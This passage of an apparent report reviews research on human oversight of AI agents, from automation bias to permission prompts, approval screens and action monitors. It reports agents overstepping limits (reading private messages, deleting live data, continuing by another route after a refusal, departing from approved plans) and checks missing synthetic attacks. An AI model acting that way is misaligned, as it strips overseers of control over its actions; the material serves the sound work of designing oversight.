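Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, explains complacency by how people divide their attention. It appears when someone has several tasks at once and manual work competes with monitoring the machine. On this account, complacency can begin as a sensible choice. A manager with ten tasks, one of which is overseeing an agent that hasn't gone wrong in months, will spend her time on the other nine. She keeps doing so after the agent's performance changes because she is no longer watching it closely enough to notice.

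Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person may accept a bad recommendation because she never looked at the evidence against it, or because she looked without taking it in. Complacency can also occur when the system gives no advice, as when a manager fails to monitor an agent that only copies invoices into a ledger.

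Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening and understanding it. A complacent manager could recover by paying attention, but one who has lost situation awareness may look at the right screen and not know what it means. Mitchell and colleagues link this loss to the change from doing a job to receiving information about it. They cite research on developers who had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble fixing even simple problems in it. The manager used to know which suppliers were awkward because she dealt with their invoices. If she has only watched a queue since January, she may have to rebuild that knowledge during an emergency, and more slowly if her skills have faded.

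People do not always notice the gaps in what they know. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An owner could make the same mistake. If the manager says after a fraud that she saw a delivery note, she may be sincerely mistaken, so the company should check what the screen displayed at the time.

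### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues studied it in laboratory searches, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. The searchers had no machine advice to defer to, so the effect can weaken an owner's checks even if she has no particular trust in her agent.

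Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they secretly added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

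The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. For example, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that any explanation other than frequency must account for radiologists doing worse when they believed the patients were real. Motivation would more plausibly have made them do better.

The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell faulty cases from sound ones (sensitivity, written *d′*) from how much evidence she needs before she reports a fault (the criterion, written *c*). Both can be calculated from the hit rate *H*, the share of real faults she reports, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of sound cases she wrongly reports:

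*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher *c* means a person is more reluctant to report a fault. In the laboratory session, the radiologists found 88 per cent of the cancers and wrongly reported 27 per cent of the healthy cases, which gives a *c* of about −0.28. In the clinic the figures were 70 and 20 per cent, which gives a *c* of 0.16, so they were more reluctant there. By this rough calculation their *d′* was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, so reluctance may not explain the whole difference.

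Across many studies, however, the main factor is reluctance to report. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to report nothing, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The more precise studies found smaller shifts, which suggests that the published average is too high. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When faults are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A screen that shows the finance manager a green tick after each successful payment could have the same effect.

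Searchers may also miss targets because they give up sooner, or because they get so used to pressing the key for "nothing here" that they press it before they have finished looking. A manager who clicks "confirm" four hundred times in a row could develop the same habit, which is a reason to give her a short time to undo each click.

A person's chance of spotting a fault depends on how often that type of fault appears, as well as on how often faults appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. So a manager who regularly catches duplicate invoices may miss a forged bank letter, because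 she has hardly ever seen one.

The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. That is mildly encouraging for invoice checks with an obvious answer, such as whether two account numbers match. Most of this research tested people searching images, and reading a payment record may differ.

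### What happens when the agent is nearly always right

A very reliable agent makes all of these problems more likely. Complacency develops over a long run of good results, and situation awareness fades because the owner seldom has to step in. The low-prevalence effect gets stronger as faults become rarer, and an agent that screens out bad invoices makes the remaining ones rarer. Suppose 20 invoices in 10,000 should not be paid and the agent stops 19 of them. The manager then has to find one bad invoice among 9,981. Most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected used targets in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, so the results may not apply directly to a rate of 0.01 per cent.

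Commission errors are also possible with such an agent, but only if the manager has evidence against its recommendation, as Skitka's students had from their accurate gauges. If the manager's screen shows only "matched", she makes the mistake because she lacks information, and being more vigilant would not prevent it.

People are reasonably slow to suspect something that hardly ever happens. A manager who held every payment that looked slightly odd would be wrong nearly every time. But if holding a sound payment costs £20 in staff time and missing a forged one costs £60,000, a hold is worthwhile whenever the chance of forgery is above about 1 in 3,000. Few people can feel the difference between a 1 in 3,000 chance and a 1 in 30,000 chance. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people also have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they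 search for rare things, even if they tell themselves that the search is important.

### Do warnings and a second person help?

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told only that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second that they *must*. A third was taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

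Learning about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Neither the order to check every instruction nor the word "Verify" had a reliable effect. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The drop in commission errors partly supports the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias, but students who had learned about the bias still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions on average. The drop is also consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, because the bias was reduced but not eliminated.

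Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from over-relying on it. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice despite such a warning.

Adding a co-pilot did not help Skitka's students. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a deputy in a finance department would have her own work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on using two people to search for rare targets. Paying two people to do every search is also expensive. An employer should therefore be wary of treating a second signature as a second check, particularly if both people see the same screen.

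### Does accountability help?

Companies that name an owner are using accountability as a remedy for over-reliance. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for how they performed, their performance did not significantly change. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link afterwards, and it may not be causal, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

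In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may have had less effect on professional pilots because they already feel responsible for an aircraft, so an experimenter can add little to that feeling. Either way, this evidence gives an employer no reason to expect that entering the finance manager's name in a register will make her check more. It may help to tell her exactly what she is accountable for, such as the accuracy of approved payments, which would give her a reason to open the delivery record. Accountability for the speed of the queue would discourage her from opening it.

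### Explanations, deciding first and forced pauses

An explanation can help a person judge advice, but it can also make bad advice look better supported. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could view a heatmap, a coloured overlay included in the AI's evaluation, and they still followed wrong suggestions. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch recommends showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it reasons. His study did not test either measure.

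Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the system's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, then could change their answers after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Deciding first therefore gives only partial protection, though these figures don't show whether seeing the AI's answer first would have been worse.

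In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing explanations alone. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking. An employer who adopted such a design for the invoice agent should expect complaints, and perhaps attempts to get round it.

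Pauses work less well against the low-prevalence effect. They give the manager time to look, but they don't make her expect to find anything. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including a compulsory delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven remedies, including slower answers and working in pairs, of which only one increased the detection of rare targets.

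The remedy that worked in that series was to insert short bursts of searches in which targets were common and to tell people the correct answer after each one, but it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues later had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of ordinary searches. Adding known targets, in a burst or scattered through the session, improved detection of the real ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent, and people took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that no target was there. Participants also had to do 50 extra searches for every 250 real ones.

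In further experiments, planted targets helped mainly with real targets of the same kind, so planted duplicate invoices would probably do little to help the finance manager spot forged bank letters. The feedback was apparently unnecessary, and the benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common. Airports in many countries already have software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

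An employer can also accidentally make oversight worse by making errors more work to report. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task similar to comparing an invoice with an order. When participants had to correct each value they flagged as wrong, they accepted more wrong values. If the manager has to fill in a form to hold a payment but can approve it with one click, the form will discourage her from finding errors. She should be able to hold a payment with one click and leave the correction to somebody else.

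### When people rely on systems too little

In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. But scepticism helps only if it leads people to check. The opposite error to over-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. This may be one reason the doctors described earlier scored lower than their language model did alone. Laux and Ruschemeier note that such errors can harm the people affected by a decision as well as the organisation.

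A person and a system can also do better together than either would alone, but this is less common than people tend to assume. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. The combination tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

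This helps the manager decide where to focus her attention. If the agent reads typed amounts more accurately than she does, her corrections will mostly introduce mistakes, and an automatic comparison with the order would be a better check. She has an advantage over the agent when a supplier of ten years suddenly asks for payment to a new account, because she can call the person she normally deals with there.

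## Approving plans and actions while the agent runs

The finance manager can phone a supplier about a new bank account only if she learns of the payment before it goes out. Somebody therefore has to decide when the agent must stop for her approval and what it shows her. There are five main arrangements, and one agent can use different ones for different actions.

| Arrangement | What the person does | With the invoice agent |
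|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Answers a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before each step | She confirms every document opened, match drafted and payment queued |
| Approve the plan | Reads the intended steps, changes them if necessary, then lets the agent carry them out | She approves a plan for clearing 300 old invoices |
| Approve only consequential actions | Answers a prompt before steps that are costly or hard to undo | She confirms payments to new accounts and little else |
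| Watch live | Follows the agent on screen and interrupts it | She watches it download invoices from a supplier's website |
| Automated check | Decides only the cases that software passes on | A second model clears routine payments and sends her the doubtful ones |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the impact of the action. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible steps, such as drafting an email instead of sending it, which makes some approvals unnecessary.

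Few people seem to watch agents as they run. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites interview evidence that experienced developers rarely do. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise found that the developers they interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

When software passes cases to a person, the company also has to make sure they reach the right one. Microsoft lets a company choose in advance who receives a computer-using agent's requests for confirmation or more information. If nobody updates that setting when the register changes, the requests may go to someone who has never read the agent's written limits.

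### One dangerous command among many

The largest test of permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

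The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published figures are enough to calculate the overlap between the refusals and the blocks.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

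If either the tester or the software check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands it missed may have looked harmless to people too.

It also matters who makes the final decision. If the check had sent the 937 commands it flagged for blocking to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have let 800 through. A warning from the check would probably have made them more careful, but nobody tested how much.

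Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session, and differences between them could explain some of the drop. The drop fits what psychologists know about how attention fades.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. A company buying such a check also needs to know how much legitimate work it blocks.

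Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. Harm rates are more informative. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the users may have been doing different work.

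When Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, the check missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user about each action. The user then has to judge prompts in a session that has already run into trouble, perhaps after hours without seeing one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study did not test this advice, but Anthropic's results are compatible with it, because reviewing one important change is a different task from answering a long series of prompts.

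### Doubtful cases that come back to a person

Most named owners outside software companies will never read a command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

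One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that an automated check sent to them. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach stopped overall |
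|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Automated check | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

The automated check escalated all seven cases of overreach to every participant in its group. Participants then approved nearly half of them. An owner who buys a check that "escalates to a human" gets a good filter, but the final protection still depends on the human's answer.

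The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules instead of deciding in advance. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have stopped every overreach of that kind without blocking any necessary action. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes, so it is not a neutral compromise.

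Some of the overreach was mild. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many real users would welcome. Participants risked none of their own money or data. The third group's approval rate was higher partly because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests, which left the more permissive people to answer them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only that group's difference from the people who approved every action remained statistically significant. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so an owner's sense of control is a poor way to choose between them.

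### Approving a plan instead of each action

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People engage more with plans, which they see before the work starts, which cover the whole task and which are easy to compare with what they wanted. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent does not show that they catch dangerous plans. The rate also varies between tools. Felder and colleagues cite a system whose engineers approved 82 per cent of its coding plans.

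When Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then checked the resulting code line by line. Reviewing the plan briefly and the result closely can be sensible for code, but it would be a bad approach to bank transfers, because the money would already be gone when the owner inspected the result.

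A plan can also look sound but rest on a false assumption. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection that the company's network did not allow. The restriction was documented only deep in another team's internal wiki, so it did not appear in the plan. If the invoice agent proposes to "match all outstanding invoices to deliveries", the manager cannot tell from this that the agent will treat a delivery as complete once the first of three pallets arrives.

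He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested both kinds of approval with 248 people and an agent that ran on a now outdated language model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its individual steps, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Two of the six tasks show why the stage matters:

- In one task, the plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent then missed a transaction. Nobody who had to accept the plan as it stood got the right result, even if they could correct individual steps. Among those who could edit the plan, 10 to 13 per cent did.
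- In another, the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose a trip that did not match the request. Letting people correct individual steps raised the success rate from between 3 and 6 per cent to between 22 and 23 per cent. Letting them edit the plan did not help.

An owner can therefore catch a mistaken intention when approving a plan, and a departure from a good one when approving an action. Most participants caught neither kind of mistake, and many trusted plans that were plausible but flawed. On the three tasks that began with a perfect plan, people who could edit the plan made it worse on average. On one of these tasks, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people could edit the plan but not correct the steps.

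Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In 16,991 runs analyzed in a study that Felder and colleagues cite, programming agents often departed from the plans they were told to follow. Good plans improved the results, but poor plans led to worse results than no plan.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved plans, but those strategies did not help people as much in stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Plans seem to work mainly by preventing problematic actions, so the manager still needs some protection while the agent runs.

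Felder and colleagues built a tool to make plans easier to review. It lists a plan's assumptions, lets people comment on or change each part, and adds criteria for judging the result. Sixteen developers compared it with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, they spent more time reviewing, and more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also reported greater control, though Yan's results are a reason to give those self-reports little weight.

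The manager already approved the plan for routine invoices when she approved the agent's written purpose, so approving it again every morning would add nothing. She should ask for a plan when the job is unusual, such as clearing a backlog after a change of records system. The plan should state what the agent will treat as proof of delivery, which invoices it will leave alone and what would make it stop.

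### When the last step looks harmless

Suppose the manager asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. The agent copies full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see that the request breaks her instruction, the manager has to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

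The example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens to judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests, making 960 decisions in all. The simplest screen briefly described the next action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a sentence above the buttons, which explained that the agent had made the attachment from raw invoice rows.

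| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. The extra benefit of connecting the facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people with the fourth screen, which connected the facts, approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so connecting the facts may not improve safety at all. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen, so one sentence may be too short to explain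 a long chain.

Better screens also made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests, a drawback that grows when unsafe requests are rare. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. If the study's rates still held for a more realistic 1,000 requests of which 10 were unsafe, a reviewer with the short description would approve between five and six unsafe requests and refuse about 80 legitimate ones. With the connected screen, she would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. Preventing three bad approvals would justify sixty extra refusals if the requests were transfers of £60,000, but not if they were corrections to postcodes. In practice, the rates would probably change too, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

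The connected screen needs a reliable source for its facts. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that records the agent's actual operations and does not use the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor includes in that file's history everything the agent read to make it, along with the histories of those sources. It then compares the proposed action with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

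In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate cases. When it could block actions directly, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and a second agent did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents used small, older models, and the monitor had a complete record. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked everything uncertain, the share of legitimate tasks completed dropped to 76.7 per cent.

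This suggests leaving clear violations to software rather than the manager. If the rule is "summary totals only" and the record shows that the file contains full rows, nobody needs to ask her. Hossain and colleagues propose sending people the unknown cases and telling them which evidence is missing. The manager might learn, for example, that the agent took part of the file from a folder the monitor cannot read. She could then open the file herself.

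### What people notice when something is wrong

Approval helps only if people recognise a problem, and in realistic tasks they seldom do. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that had secretly been turned against them. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, replying to email and comparing travel options. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants, in neutral terms, whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

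People noticed something odd in 8.6 per cent of cases with a static notice at the start, 20 per cent with a reminder beside every response, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. Even 25 per cent is low, because the alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. Far fewer people correctly identified the problem, only 2.7 per cent of participants by Li and colleagues' headline figure. Their article gives two different sets of sizes for the three groups, so the comparison between warnings is less certain than the low level of awareness overall.

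Interrupting people with an alert helped most when they could easily check the output. When the agent wrote a cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3 per cent with the static notice to 40 per cent with the alert. Travel comparisons take longer to check, and for those the share rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent. An alert about a changed bank account is therefore likely to work better if it shows the old and new account numbers side by side, with the supplier's known phone number below.

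Warnings could also backfire. People who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings made the system seem well protected. People who had felt sure they could spot AI problems did about as well as those who had not. Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are more vulnerable than others, but the two groups differed only slightly with the static notice (6.8 against 9.6 per cent), which is weak support for a general rule.

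In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues found that supervising an agent produced better outcomes. They built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading claims of urgency. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight recorded runs of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. The participants could pause a recording, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping it.

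When supervising, people avoided the manipulation more often for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. With pre-ticked boxes, for example, avoidance rose from 33.3 to 80 per cent. However, Operator itself probably accounts for much of this improvement. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 designs at least 90 per cent of the time, but their rates for the five it had asked about ranged from 25 to 82 per cent.

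Participants were also slightly less likely to notice the manipulation when supervising, and reported noticing none in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of tasks they did themselves. Some looked only at the item the agent had selected and never saw the alternatives. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised on returning to the website that they might be too small. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

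Participants often avoided harm by stopping the task at the first unexpected action, without identifying the manipulation. This habit is useful for an owner, who can put a payment on hold before she understands what has gone wrong. Participants were happy to delegate form-filling and searching but wanted to make consequential decisions themselves, especially about money. They also wanted the agent to offer them a choice when there were several reasonable options.

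### What the owner should approve herself

The manager should personally approve an action if a mistake would be hard to undo and she can find out something the software cannot. A first payment to a changed bank account meets both conditions. So does an unusual settlement with a supplier in dispute, since she may know what the two companies agreed.

If only the first condition holds, her approval adds little, however large the payment. Her table of permissions already covers actions that are forbidden or easy to undo. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the action goes ahead. A bank transfer should instead wait if she doesn't answer, for example because she is in a meeting.

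This leaves her with few requests, but each one needs time. People typically took 33 seconds per request with the connected screen, so ten requests would take less than six minutes. A single phone call to a supplier could take that long, and the company should allow for such calls when deciding how many requests she can handle.

### What each request must show

A useful request for one of those payments might read:

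An agent asks its owner to approve a payment of £12,420 to Harlow Office Supplies at 5 p.m. that day. It reminds the owner of their rule to phone the supplier before the first payment to a changed account. It reports that the account changed on Tuesday after an email from the supplier, and that there is no record of a phone call. The order and the price match, but the delivery record is missing. The company can cancel the payment until 5 p.m., and after that cancellation depends on the bank. From the request, the owner can open the old and new account details, the email, the order, and the supplier's phone number from the original contract.

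The request includes the manager's own rule, so she does not have to remember it. It also includes the exact action, the relevant earlier events and a note that a document is missing. The phone number comes from the contract because a fraudster could have put a false one in the email. The facts should come from the company's systems, since the agent's description of its work may be wrong. If the amount or the account changes after she approves, her approval should lapse.

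She also needs to know whether she can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show this. Many current prompts do not even make an action's effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

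A good display can still give an owner false assurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped people find errors in an agent's work faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Before relying on a new approval screen, the company should test it on requests for which it already knows the right answers.

A refusal also needs a clear effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If the manager refuses to pay a new account, her refusal should put the whole invoice on hold until she or a clerk releases it. The agent should not split the invoice into two smaller payments that need no approval.

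### When a prompt does harm

The most obvious harm comes from too many prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, users had set the agent to approve its own actions, and the alternative could be hundreds of prompts in a session. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore lead users to turn approval off. A long run of approvals also doesn't prove that the agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the manager has approved the last two hundred requests, the company should not offer her an "always allow" button until it finds out whether she opened the documents.

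An approval prompt also does harm when it replaces a firm limit. An employer might let the agent edit suppliers' bank details because the manager has to approve each change. The employer would then be relying on a person who may be answering her fiftieth prompt of the day, instead of a rule that works every time. Other safeguards may weaken too, if colleagues stop checking the changes because they believe she does.

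Finally, a prompt can make the manager a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. If she approves "Send report.csv to the auditor" without being told that the file contains confidential rows, the log will still record that she authorised the disclosure. The company should store what the screen displayed along with her answer, so that investigators can see what she had a chance to know.

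## Checking work the agent has finished

The finance manager approves only a few of the agent's actions in advance, so she first sees most of its work when it is complete. Suppose the agent has processed a backlog of 300 old invoices and reports that it queued 288 payments and held 12 invoices. The queue looks tidy and there are no error messages. She must decide whether to accept the work before the payments go to the bank. She is most likely to miss silent defects, which are errors that the available checks do not reveal.

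### Where checking breaks down

The most detailed evidence on how people deal with silent defects comes from programming, where it is easy to establish whether finished work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two and had a silent defect in two.

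Participants could not hand over the code until it passed automatic checks. They couldn't see what the checks contained, but the instructions warned that they covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, so a participant could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or trying examples.

The study produced usable results for 71 silent-defect cases. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of them. In 40, they examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 of those they found evidence that revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent.

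| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed: relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Missed: checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Missed: examined a plausible risk that was not the actual defect | 5 |
| Missed: produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed by another route | 2 |

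In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined anything specific to the task. Many of these participants did try to check the work, but they only reran the example from the task description or asked the agent to "check" its code without mentioning what might be wrong with it. When participants did examine a relevant risk, they ended up with correct code in 26 of 40 cases. This doesn't prove that relevant checks caused the better results, because better programmers may be more likely both to examine relevant risks and to end up with correct code.

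Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person believes she has checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see her do, such as running the code or reopening the task description. Effective oversight means she found the defect and dealt with it. If the finance manager spends an hour opening invoices and feels satisfied with her check, she has shown the first two kinds, but she may still have missed a payment for goods that never arrived.

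### Confidence, effort and skill

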